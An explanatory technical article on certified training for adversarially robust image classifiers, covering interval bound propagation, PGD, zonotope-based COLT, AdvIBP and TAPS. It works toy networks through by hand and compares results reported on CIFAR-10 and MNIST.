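# Certified training that bounds a network's early layers and attacks its later ones

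## What problem does splitting a network between bounds and attacks address?

Certified training is a set of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can prove they resist small changes in the input. Most of the research uses image classifiers. Someone who knows a classifier's weights can often change its answer by altering each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Testing a network against the known ways of finding such images is enough for many purposes, but safety-critical systems need more, because a failed attack does not show that a better one would fail too. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) mentions one such system, software that advises unmanned aircraft on manoeuvres.

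The main difficulty in training a provably robust network is computing, for each training image, the worst effect of any allowed alteration. Exact computation is too slow, so training methods estimate it. Attacks underestimate the worst effect, and mathematical bounds overestimate it. A few methods, including COLT and TAPS, bound the network's early layers and attack its later ones so that the two errors partly offset each other.

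### The worst-case loss

A classifier f takes an input x, for instance a list of pixel values, and returns one score, or logit, for every class. The class with the highest logit is its prediction. The allowed alterations form a ball of radius ε around x in the maximum norm:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j }

Each pixel value may change by up to ε independently of the others, so the "ball" is a cube. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs, the usual values of ε are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, they are 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

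Let y be the correct class. The logit difference dᵢ(x′) = fᵢ(x′) − f_y(x′) compares a wrong class i with the correct one. The network classifies x′ correctly when all these differences are negative, and it is robust at x when they stay negative over the whole ball. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the same quantities:

L(x′, y) = ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ(x′))), with the sum over all i ≠ y

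This loss rises with each difference, so an upper bound on every difference gives an upper bound on the loss.

The worst-case loss at x is the largest value of L anywhere in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the target of training, in what is now the standard min-max objective:

minimise over the weights θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(x′, y) for x′ in B(x, ε)

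A network for which this number was close to zero would be robust by definition. Ordinary gradient descent can handle the minimisation over weights, but the inner maximum is NP-hard to compute exactly, as Kaulen and colleagues note.

A complete verifier can decide any robustness question given enough time. Some complete verifiers translate the network into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU (the function max(0, z), which acts on each neuron between the linear layers). MN-BaB, the verifier behind many results in this field, computes bounds with polyhedra. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into a case where some ReLU is on and a case where it is off, and tries again on each. The number of cases can grow exponentially. Training would need a new answer for every image after every change to the weights, so complete verifiers are impractical until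 training has finished.

A toy network makes the quantities easy to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers and a single logit difference d:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and k₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

d = 2k₁ + k₂ − 13

At x = (0, 0), d is −9. Its largest value over the ball of radius ε = 1 is −3, at the corner (1, 1), so the network is robust at x.

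### Training against attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the worst input by climbing. It starts at a random point in the ball, uses the gradient to find which way each coordinate should move to raise the loss, moves every coordinate by a fixed step η in that direction, and clips whatever has left the ball back to its edge:

x′ ← clip(x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′, y)))

After a set number of attack steps, PGD training updates the weights on the point it has reached instead of the original image. That point is an allowed input, so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. PGD training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

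The size of the gap can depend on where the attack happens to start. In the toy network, an attack that starts with x₂ below zero pushes x₁ up to 1 but does not raise x₂, because k₂ is zero throughout that half of the ball, so it stops at d = −5. An attack that starts with x₂ above zero reaches the true worst case of −3. With two inputs, a few restarts would almost certainly find that worst case, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a few restarts may not be enough.

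Mądry and colleagues had evidence that this matters less than one might fear. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a case where PGD missed a successful attack. On a small network that looked robust, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no alteration within ε = 0.1 that changed an image's classification from eight. Exhaustive search found one that changed it to two.

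### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) approaches the maximum from above. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the intervals [xⱼ − ε, xⱼ + ε] at the input. The resulting region, with one independent interval per neuron, is a box. For an affine layer z ↦ Wz + b it is convenient to describe the box by its centre μ and its radius r, half the width of each interval:

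new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Carrying the intervals through to the output gives an upper bound on every logit difference. Putting those bounds into the cross-entropy formula gives the interval loss, which is never below the worst-case loss.

The whole computation takes about as much computing as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one run through the training data) with standard training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with PGD.

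For the toy network the rules give the following intervals:

| Quantity | Interval from IBP | Values that allowed inputs produce |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x₁ + x₂ + 1 and x₁ − x₂ + 1 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| h₁, h₂ | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| k₁ | [0, 6] | [0, 4] |
| k₂ | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| d | [−13, 2] | [−13, −3] |

An interval of width 2 at the input has become one of width 15 at the output, where the true width is 10. Each interval is exact up to the first hidden layer, but the box they form there is already too large. h₁ reaches 3 only at the input (1, 1), and h₂ reaches 3 only at (1, −1), so no input brings both to 3. The box still contains the point (3, 3) because its intervals are independent. A point that is inside the computed region but that no allowed input can reach is called a spurious point. The next layer adds h₁ and h₂, so this spurious point produces a bound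 of 6 where the true maximum is 4. The last layer then combines the largest k₁ with the largest k₂, although they require different values of h₂. The final bound on d is 2, so IBP cannot prove that this network is robust, even though it is.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, give a similar example with a single hidden layer, where the true maximum is −0.3 and the box gives an upper bound of 0.6. In their measurements, most linear and convolutional layers enlarged the box's radius by a factor of between 10 and 100, and the ReLUs in between only partly reversed this growth.

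### What the two kinds of training produce

Natural accuracy is the share of test samples that a trained network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks that the researchers tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the classification correct under every allowed perturbation. The share on which the network is truly robust lies between its certified and adversarial accuracy.

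Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same architecture with many methods under one tuning procedure. Their results for PGD and IBP on CIFAR-10 are these:

| Radius | Training | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

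Standard training, which ignores robustness, gave 91.27% natural accuracy. The reported certified accuracies of zero are based on only ten samples. MN-BaB had 1,000 seconds for each sample and certified none of the ten, so the team stopped there. Ten samples cannot rule out a certified accuracy of a few per cent, and a failed proof does not mean that the network is fragile at that sample. Still, a network with 72% adversarial accuracy and almost no certificates is of little use to anyone who wants a guarantee.

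PGD training lowers the loss at individual points but does not penalize large boxes around them. Unstable ReLUs make such networks hard to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines these as ReLUs whose input interval contains both negative and positive values. A stable ReLU is linear over the whole ball and easy to treat exactly, but an unstable one may force the verifier to consider two cases. Müller and colleagues found few unstable ReLUs in networks produced by certified training.

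IBP training fails in the opposite direction. The upper bound on a logit difference is the sum of its value at the centre of the box and the radius of the box. Lowering the value at the centre makes the network more accurate, but lowering the radius requires smaller weights or more neurons that stay switched off, and both reduce the network's capacity to tell classes apart. When the radius grows tenfold or more in a layer, it dominates the sum, and training mostly shrinks the radius. The literature calls this over-regularisation. Much of this shrinking guards against spurious points, which no attacker could exploit.

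In exchange, the networks become very easy to certify. Gowal and colleagues compared the error rate that IBP alone can guarantee with the rate from a mixed-integer solver that had ten minutes per sample. For IBP-trained networks on CIFAR-10, the two rates were 55.88% and 49.98% at 2/255. At 8/255 they were 68.44% and 67.96%, so training had reshaped the network until IBP's crude bound was almost as good as the solver's.

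### Sound losses and sound certificates

A training loss is sound if it is never below the true worst-case loss. The interval loss is sound, unlike the PGD loss. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) sort certified training methods by this property. The unsound methods include those that aim to estimate the worst-case loss closely without guaranteeing an upper bound on it.

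Certified training can use an unsound loss because a separate program, the verifier, certifies the network after training and takes the finished weights as they are. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a sample on which some allowed input changes the answer, and its soundness does not depend on how the weights were chosen. An unsound loss can produce a network that is fragile, or one that is robust but too hard to verify. In either case the certified accuracy is low, but the certificates that the verifier does issue are no weaker.

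To certify a prediction, Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclose everything the network can output for allowed inputs in a larger region. If no point in that region changes the predicted class, no reachable output does either. An incomplete verifier such as IBP does only this kind of check and leaves undecided any sample it cannot certify. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some samples undecided. Gowal and colleagues count these as errors, which can only make the network look less robust than it is.

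Rounding can make a verifier unsound in practice, because a proof that holds for real numbers can fail for the floating-point numbers that computers use. Singh, Gehr and colleagues therefore designed their verifier DeepZ, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, to round every bound outwards. A sound training loss would not fix this problem, because it is in the verifier.

### Bounds for the early layers, an attack for the later ones

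If boxes are too loose, the obvious remedy is a tighter region. The best-known candidate is the zonotope, a set of the form a + Ae, where a is a centre, A is a matrix and each entry of the vector e ranges over [−1, 1]. A box is the special case in which each neuron has its own entry of e, and *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) writes it as a + diag(d)e. In a general zonotope, several neurons can share an entry, so the region can represent how they vary together. Before the first ReLUs, the toy network's two neurons are 1 + e₁ + e₂ and 1 + e₁ − e₂. Their sum is 2 + 2e₁, which is at most 4, whereas the box allows 6.

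Affine layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly, but an unstable ReLU requires an approximation. Singh and colleagues enclose the ReLU's graph in a sloping band, which adds one new entry to e for each unstable neuron. In the toy network, their rule bounds h₁ + h₂ by 4.5, while the true maximum is 4 and the box bound is 6.

Tighter bounds are useful for certifying a finished network but have mostly disappointed in training. Müller and colleagues report that training with loose interval bounds (IBP) consistently gives better networks than training with tighter ones. They cite work by Jovanović and colleagues that traces this to harder optimisation problems, because the tighter bounds respond to changes in the weights in ways that make gradient descent less effective. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still describe IBP-based methods as the best available. A better training loss therefore has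 to come closer to the worst case than the interval loss while remaining about as easy to optimise.

One answer is to split the network into a bounded segment, made up of the early layers, and an attacked segment, made up of the later ones. Bound propagation through the early layers gives a region that contains everything they can output. PGD then runs on the later layers, searching this region instead of the ball around the image. The point it finds is a latent adversarial example, and training minimises the loss at that point or a loss built from several such points. The split point is usually stated as the number of ReLU layers in the attacked segment.

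In the toy network one can cut after the first hidden layer, where the box is [0, 3] for both h₁ and h₂. Inside this box d increases with both neurons, so PGD climbs to (3, 3) from any start and returns d = −1. The other possible cuts give the rest of this table:

| ReLU layers attacked | Region that PGD searches | Estimate of the largest d | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | box after the second hidden layer | 2 | 2.13 |
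| 1 | box after the first hidden layer | −1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | the input ball | −3 or −5 | 0.05 or 0.007 |

The true values are −3 and 0.05. The estimate equals the interval bound when the attacked segment contains no ReLUs, and it is plain PGD when the segment contains all of them. The estimate in the middle row is still too high because the attack ended at a spurious point, but it is much closer to the true value than the interval bound is.

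The estimate may not overestimate the worst-case loss. With a perfect attack it would, because the box at the cut contains every reachable point, so any unsoundness comes from the attack failing to find the worst point in that box. The estimate cannot exceed the interval bound on the loss computed from the same box, but whether it falls below that bound by the right amount is an open question for any given network.

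The bounds come first because box errors compound, with each layer enlarging the region it receives, including any spurious points. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) studies how the looseness of these bounds depends on a network's depth and width. Stopping the propagation early avoids the layers where the excess would be greatest. The later layers must still learn to withstand spurious points at the cut, which reduces accuracy somewhat, but a verifier that starts from the same region would also have to rule out those points. COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, is based on this observation, and its attack searches a convex region for the points that make verification fail. COLT computes the region with zonotopes, while TAPS, the method of Mao and colleagues, uses boxes.

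Other research uses the name "latent adversarial training" for attacks on hidden layers whose size limits are not derived from bounds on the input region. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, try a range of hand-picked limits on the hidden perturbation. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, scale the limit to the average shift that input attacks cause in the attacked layer. Limits set in these ways may exclude points that allowed inputs reach, and neither group aims to produce a certificate.

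## How does COLT train a network layer by layer?

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, ICLR 2020) presented COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training. A verifier computes the zonotope at the split point, and an adversary runs PGD inside it. If the later layers misclassify even one point in the zonotope, certification from that region fails, even if no allowed input produces that point. The later layers therefore train on the points the adversary finds as though they were real.

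Balunović and Vechev noticed that adversarial training and bound-based training maximise the same loss, one over the input ball and the other over the region computed at the output. They describe the two as "different ends of the same spectrum" (quoted in Li's reading notes, *Provable Defense*, 2020). COLT starts at the adversarial end and moves towards the bound-based end during training.

### One stage for each split point

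The first stage is ordinary adversarial training, which uses PGD to search the input ball and updates every layer. COLT then freezes the first layer, computes the zonotope that this layer outputs, attacks inside that zonotope and updates only the remaining layers. Each later stage freezes one more layer and moves the attack one layer deeper.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Balunović and Vechev used a network with three convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 250 neurons and an output layer. A ReLU follows every layer except the last, and training takes four stages. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, repeated the training with 200 epochs per stage and tested the network after each one. They also measured its accuracy under a 150-step attack inside the region after the third ReLU layer, the "latent accuracy"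 in this table:

| Stage | Frozen layers | ReLU layers attacked | Latent accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | first convolution | 3 | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| 3 | first two convolutions | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | all three convolutions | 1 | 62.1% | 59.6% |

Certified accuracy rose by almost 20 points between the end of stage 1 and the end of training, mostly in stages 2 and 3. The deeper attacks may not be the only cause, since each stage also added 200 epochs of training and most stages penalised the bounds of a new layer. Those penalties probably explain why the network already had 40% certified accuracy after stage 1, when plain PGD training gives almost none.

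### What each stage minimises

Let j be the number of frozen layers and C_j(x) the region after them, so that C₀(x) is the input ball. Let A_j be the highest loss that an attack finds in C_j(x). De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write the objective in a form equivalent to this:

minimise over the unfrozen weights θ the average of κ · (A_j + ρ_j · S) + (1 − κ) · A_{j−1} + λ · ‖θ‖₁

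The factor κ rises linearly from 0 to 1 during the first part of a stage, so the later layers' training shifts gradually from attacks in the previous region to attacks in the new one. Without κ, these layers would suddenly have to classify spurious points that were absent from their earlier training. The first stage has no previous region, so A_{j−1} is the loss on the unaltered image, and training moves from standard to adversarial.

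S is a penalty on unstable ReLUs, summed over the neurons of the first unfrozen layer. A neuron whose input ranges over [l, u] contributes

max(0, −l) · max(0, u)

This product is zero for a stable ReLU. For an unstable one, it equals the area of the sloping band that the zonotope method puts around the ReLU's graph. The band is u − l wide and −lu/(u − l) high, so its area is −lu. In the toy network, both neurons of the first hidden layer have the input interval [−1, 3], so each contributes 3 to the penalty. Training can lower it by moving either end of the interval to or past zero, or closer to zero.

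The last term, ‖θ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the unfrozen weights. It favours small weights, which enlarge a region less as it passes through a layer.

COLT also trains against larger perturbations than it must certify. De Palma and colleagues report that the radius in the CIFAR-10 experiments was between 1.05 and 1.512 times the target. Both the radius and the penalty weight ρ_j start high and fall from stage to stage, and the last stage has no stability penalty. The learning rate can also differ between stages, so anyone who applies COLT to a new network has several schedules to tune.

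### Attacking inside a zonotope

PGD has to bring its point back into the allowed region after every step. In the input ball this means clipping each coordinate separately, but that does not work in a zonotope, whose coordinates depend on one another. The slides for *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* use a two-dimensional example:

x′₁ = 2e₁ − e₂ and x′₂ = e₁ + e₂, with e₁ and e₂ in [−1, 1]

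The region is a parallelogram with corners (3, 0), (1, 2), (−3, 0) and (−1, −2). Within it, x′₁ ranges over [−3, 3] and x′₂ over [−2, 2]. Clipping each coordinate to its own interval would allow the point (3, 2), which lies outside the parallelogram because x′₁ + x′₂ equals 3e₁ and cannot exceed 3.

One could instead find the nearest point of the zonotope by solving for the e, with entries in [−1, 1], that brings a + Ae closest to the point the attack has reached. This is easy in two dimensions, but on CIFAR-10, e has 3,072 entries for the pixels and another for every unstable ReLU in the frozen layers, and the attack would have to solve for e again for every image at every step.

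COLT avoids the problem by moving e instead of x′. Every e in the cube [−1, 1]ᵐ, where m is the number of entries, gives a point of the zonotope, so it is enough to clip e. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to e is Aᵀ times the gradient with respect to x′. One attack step, with step size α, is therefore

e ← clip(e + α · Aᵀ∇L, −1, 1), then x′ ← a + Ae

Suppose that in the slides' example the loss increases with x′₁ at a rate of 1 and does not depend on x′₂. Then ∇L is (1, 0) and Aᵀ∇L is (2, −1). Starting from e = (0, 0) with α = 0.4, the attack goes as follows:

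| Step | e before clipping | e after clipping | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.8, −0.4) | (2.0, 0.4) |
| 2 | (1.6, −0.8) | (1, −0.8) | (2.8, 0.2) |
| 3 | (1.8, −1.2) | (1, −1) | (3, 0) |

The attack ends at the corner where x′₁ is largest. Clipping e does not always give the nearest point in the zonotope. In step 2, for example, the unclipped e corresponds to (4, 0.8). The nearest point in the zonotope is the corner (3, 0), but clipping gives a different point. This is not a problem because the attack is ordinary PGD on e, with a cube as the allowed region.

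The toy network shows what a zonotope changes compared with a box. After its first hidden layer, the region is

h₁ = 1.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.75e₂ + 0.375e₃

h₂ = 1.125 + 0.75e₁ − 0.75e₂ + 0.375e₄

where e₃ and e₄ come from the two unstable ReLUs. The logit difference d is largest when all four entries are 1, which gives the point (3, 1.5) and d = −2.5. That point is still spurious, since the only input with h₁ = 3 has h₂ = 1. But −2.5 is much closer to the true worst case of −3 than the box's −1.

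A tighter region also leaves less margin for error when the attack is weak. If PGD starts with e₂ = −0.5 and the other entries at zero, k₂ is zero and the gradient does not move e₂. The attack stops at d = −4, below the true worst case. In the box, PGD reached the worst corner from any start, and a somewhat weaker result would still have been above −3.

### Keeping the zonotopes affordable

COLT never constructs the full matrix A. The first convolution of the CIFAR-10 network has 32,768 outputs, so A would have about 100 million entries for a single image, even before adding columns for unstable ReLUs. The attack only needs the products Ae and Aᵀ∇L, and A is a product of weight matrices and ReLU slopes, with extra columns for the ReLU errors. Multiplying a vector by these factors one after another takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary pass through the frozen layers.

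Bounds on individual neurons are harder to get, and COLT needs them to construct the band around each ReLU and to compute the stability penalty. In a zonotope, neuron i ranges over aᵢ ± Σⱼ|Aᵢⱼ|, and the sum of absolute values does not reduce to a few matrix-vector products. COLT therefore estimates the sum with Cauchy random projections. Let r be a vector of independent random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution. Then Σⱼ Aᵢⱼrⱼ also has a Cauchy distribution, and the median of its absolute value is exactly Σⱼ|Aᵢⱼ|. COLT multiplies A by multiple such vectors and takes the median of the absolute values for each neuron. In the slides' example, the row for x′₁ is (2, −1), so the median of |2r₁ − r₂| is |2| + |−1| = 3.

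This technique came from earlier research on training with bounds. According to *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), the computation it requires grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons, while that of previous approaches grew quadratically. However, the bounds are only estimates, and when one is too low, the zonotope COLT trains on can miss some points that allowed inputs reach. This affects training but doesn't affect the certificates.

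### Certifying the finished network

Xu and colleagues describe COLT's certification as a sequence of attempts that require increasing amounts of computation. The verifier first uses only linear relaxations, which replace every ReLU with a simple convex region. If that fails to certify the image, it encodes the last layer exactly, as a mixed-integer program. If that fails too, it adds up to 50 yes-or-no variables for the ReLUs after the last convolution and encloses the others in triangles. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU's graph over a given interval, and it has half the area of the zonotope's band. If all three attempts fail, the image counts as uncertified.

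In the toy network, the first attempt would succeed. Carrying the zonotope through to the output gives an upper bound of −2.125 on d, compared with 2 from interval arithmetic. Treating the second layer of ReLUs exactly lowers the bound to −2.5, the largest value of d over the region after the first hidden layer.

Treating some ReLUs exactly matters more in larger networks. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that methods that relax each ReLU separately cannot exceed a certain level of tightness. According to Li's notes, Balunović and Vechev pointed out that this limit does not apply to their combination of relaxed and exact steps. The combination is slow, however, and SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), the group behind COLT, warns on its code page that certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days.

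### Results on CIFAR-10

At 2/255, *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* reports 78.4% natural and 60.5% certified accuracy for COLT. The best concurrent result was 71.5% and 54.0%, from CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones during training. COLT's network was also much smaller, with 2.1 million parameters compared with 17.2 million for CROWN-IBP.

At 8/255 it did worse, with 51.7% natural and 27.5% certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues list 54.5% and 30.5% for CROWN-IBP, and 48.28% and 34.42% for a 2021 version of IBP. Both came from the larger network, so the comparison mixes the training method with the size of the model. Xu and colleagues trained the methods on the same architecture, with the same settings and the same certification procedure:

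| Radius | Training | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 80.0% | 58.6% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.6% | 48.6% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 58.0% | 47.8% |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.3% | 26.7% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.5% | 26.3% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 47.8% | 24.9% |

(Xu and colleagues report both the 58.6% here and the 59.6% after stage 4 for COLT at 2/255.) Under the same settings, COLT kept a large lead at 2/255 and a negligible one at 8/255. Those settings may have suited COLT better than its rivals, since IBP reaches about 35% at 8/255 with a suitable network and careful tuning. COLT could not easily use a bigger network, because each extra layer adds a stage and the zonotopes need a lot of memory. Balunović and Vechev thought that a relaxation that needed less memory would have improved at least one of their experiments.

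The same team proposed a penalty that keeps the network's output steady around images it misclassifies. Added to COLT, it raised certified accuracy at 2/255 to 62.8% and lowered natural accuracy to 77.7%.

### The cost of freezing layers

Once COLT freezes a layer, later stages cannot change it. Suppose that the zonotope after the second convolution contains many spurious points that the rest of the network cannot classify. The best remedy might be a different first convolution with a tighter output region, but its weights are already fixed, so training can only adjust the later layers. A layer's only direct training towards tight bounds is the stability penalty in the stage just before it freezes, and that penalty measures the area of the ReLU bands whether or not they affect the classification. TAPS later removed the restriction on changing earlier layers by using a gradient connector,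 which lets both segments of the network train together.

Training in stages is also slow. De Palma and colleagues ran the original code on one Nvidia Titan V graphics card, and it needed 174,000 seconds, or about 48 hours, for the 2/255 network. The smaller 8/255 network took about 12 hours. They then rewrote COLT in a faster programming framework and compared it with their own method, IBP-R, using a newer verifier for both:

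| Radius | Training | Natural | Certified | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37% | 61.88% | 8.5 hours |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 2.6 hours |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94% | 28.73% | 2.9 hours |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43% | 27.87% | 1.6 hours |

IBP-R runs PGD on the input without splitting the network, in a ball 2.1 times the target radius at 2/255 and 1.7 times at 8/255, and uses IBP bounds to penalise unstable ReLUs in all layers at once. COLT also has an enlarged attack and a stability penalty, and these were enough for IBP-R to match its accuracy at 2/255. This casts doubt on how much of COLT's success came from attacking hidden layers. The comparison slightly favours IBP-R, because De Palma and colleagues tuned its settings on the test images and left COLT's as published, but tuning is unlikely to account for the whole result.

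### AdvIBP trains the bounds as well

Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, objected to relying on latent attacks. In their experiments, strong latent adversarial examples were easy to find whenever the region was loose, and these examples lay far from the region's edge. Training on them makes the later layers tolerate a loose region but does not necessarily tighten it. COLT's penalties are meant to tighten the region, but Fan and Li point out that the penalties don't guarantee tighter bounds and that someone has to choose each coefficient by hand.

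AdvIBP minimises the interval loss together with an adversarial loss. When the attack is on the input, the adversarial loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and the interval loss is an upper bound, so training lowers both bounds. To save time, the attack takes a single gradient step from a random start.

The two losses can pull the weights in different directions. When their gradients point broadly the same way (their dot product is positive), AdvIBP moves along the line that bisects the angle between them. When they conflict, it gives one loss priority and removes from that loss's gradient whatever would raise the other. For example, let the adversarial gradient be (1, 0) and the interval gradient (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1. If the adversarial loss has priority, AdvIBP uses

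(1, 0) + ½ · (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

A small step against this vector lowers the adversarial loss and, to first order, leaves the interval loss unchanged.

Which loss gets priority depends on how good the attack was. Fan and Li measure this by how much further the attack could still raise the loss if the loss were linear around the point it found:

ε · ‖∇L‖₁ − ⟨x_adv − x, ∇L⟩

A value of zero means that every coordinate has already moved as far as it can in the direction its gradient indicates. If the value is below a threshold, the attack counts as strong and the adversarial loss takes priority over the interval loss; above the threshold, the order is reversed. The threshold falls to zero during training, so the interval loss takes priority in most conflicts towards the end. In practice, AdvIBP computes the weights of the two losses from running averages of past gradients, because weights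 that depended on the current batch would bias the update. Compared with adding the two losses, this scheme reduced errors under IBP verification by 9.1% to 31.9%.

Fan and Li report verified error, the share of test samples without a certificate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it was 66.57%, which is a certified accuracy of 33.43%, against 27.5% for COLT. CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 66.94% on the same network, so most of that advantage is not specific to AdvIBP. On MNIST at 0.3, their lowest verified error was 6.60%, against 6.68% for CROWN-IBP. They got it with AdvCROWN-IBP, a variant that uses CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds early in training. Plain AdvIBP had a verified error of 8.23% on that network, but much of this was due to the loose bounds used to verify it. With a tighter verifier, on 1,000 random test images, AdvIBP's error was 5.7% and CROWN-IBP's was 6.2%.

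Fan and Li also combined their joint loss with COLT's procedure, freezing one layer after another and attacking the region at the last frozen layer. These latent attacks lowered the verified error, mostly in the first two layers. But the network was already competitive before any layer was frozen, when the attack was still on the input. With an interval loss, latent attacks seem to be a useful addition, not the main source of certified robustness that COLT's stages suggest they are. Layerwise training was still slow with the joint loss, taking about six days on four graphics cards for the largest CIFAR-10 network.

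At 2/255, AdvIBP did much worse than COLT. Its largest network had a verified error of 51.66%, against 39.5% for COLT, and misclassified 40.61% of unaltered test images, against 21.6%. Fan and Li suspect that at such a small radius, minimising the interval loss takes away too much of the network's capacity to learn. COLT has no interval loss, so it avoids this problem, but it also cannot tighten the regions of the layers it has frozen.

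## How does TAPS turn interval bounds and a latent attack into one loss?

Mao and colleagues presented TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks) at NeurIPS 2023. It keeps one split point throughout training and, unlike COLT, trains the layers on both sides of it together.

### From an image to a loss

For each training image, TAPS computes its loss in three steps:

1. IBP carries the input ball through the bounded segment, which gives a box at the split point.
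2. For each wrong class i, PGD searches the box for the point z at which the logit difference dᵢ(z) is largest. This takes one attack per wrong class, so nine for a ten-class problem.
3. The largest values found, written mᵢ here, go into the cross-entropy formula:

L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(mᵢ)), with the sum over all i ≠ y

The interval loss has the same form, with IBP's upper bounds in place of the mᵢ, and the TAPS loss can never exceed it.

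As in the input ball, PGD can clip each coordinate of the box separately. In the source code of CTRAIN, a software library for certified training, the *taps* module starts each attack at a random point in the box. At every step, it moves each coordinate by the same fraction of its neuron's interval, in the direction that raises the logit difference. A step of fixed length would be too short for some neurons and too long for others, because some intervals in a hidden layer can be much wider than others, whereas those in the input ball are all equally wide. By default the attack takes 20 steps. The first five each cover a fifth of the interval, together enough to cross the whole box, and the later ones are much shorter. The attack returns the best point it has visited, which need not be the last.

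### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input x, two hidden layers and two classes, so there is only one logit difference d:

z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x)

s = z₁ + z₂

d = ReLU(s) − 0.5 · ReLU(s − 1) − 1.2

The input x can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. At most one of z₁ and z₂ is positive for any input, so s equals |x| and never exceeds 1. The term with s − 1 is therefore always zero, and d is at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the network is robust.

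If TAPS cuts the network after the first hidden layer, IBP gives the interval [0, 1] for both z₁ and z₂. Inside this box d rises with s, so the worst point is (1, 1), which no input produces. At that point, s = 2 and d = 2 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3.

Full IBP continues with intervals through the second hidden layer, where ReLU(s) ranges over [0, 2] and ReLU(s − 1) over [0, 1]. Its upper bound on d is 2 − 0 − 1.2 = 0.8, which combines the largest value of ReLU(s) with the smallest value of ReLU(s − 1). No single s gives both values, because the first occurs only at s = 2 and the second only when s is at most 1.

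| Method | Largest d | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.2 | 0.60 |
| TAPS with a perfect attack | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Full IBP | 0.8 | 1.17 |

IBP overestimates d by 1. Half of that error comes from the spurious point at the cut, and TAPS also has this half. The other half comes from the later layers, and TAPS avoids it by evaluating those layers at individual points.

A weak attack can bring the estimate down further, even below the true value. Suppose that PGD starts at (0.1, 0.2) and moves each coordinate by 0.2 per step:

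| Steps taken | Point reached | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.2) | −0.9 | 0.34 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.6) | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 4 | (0.9, 1) | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.85 |

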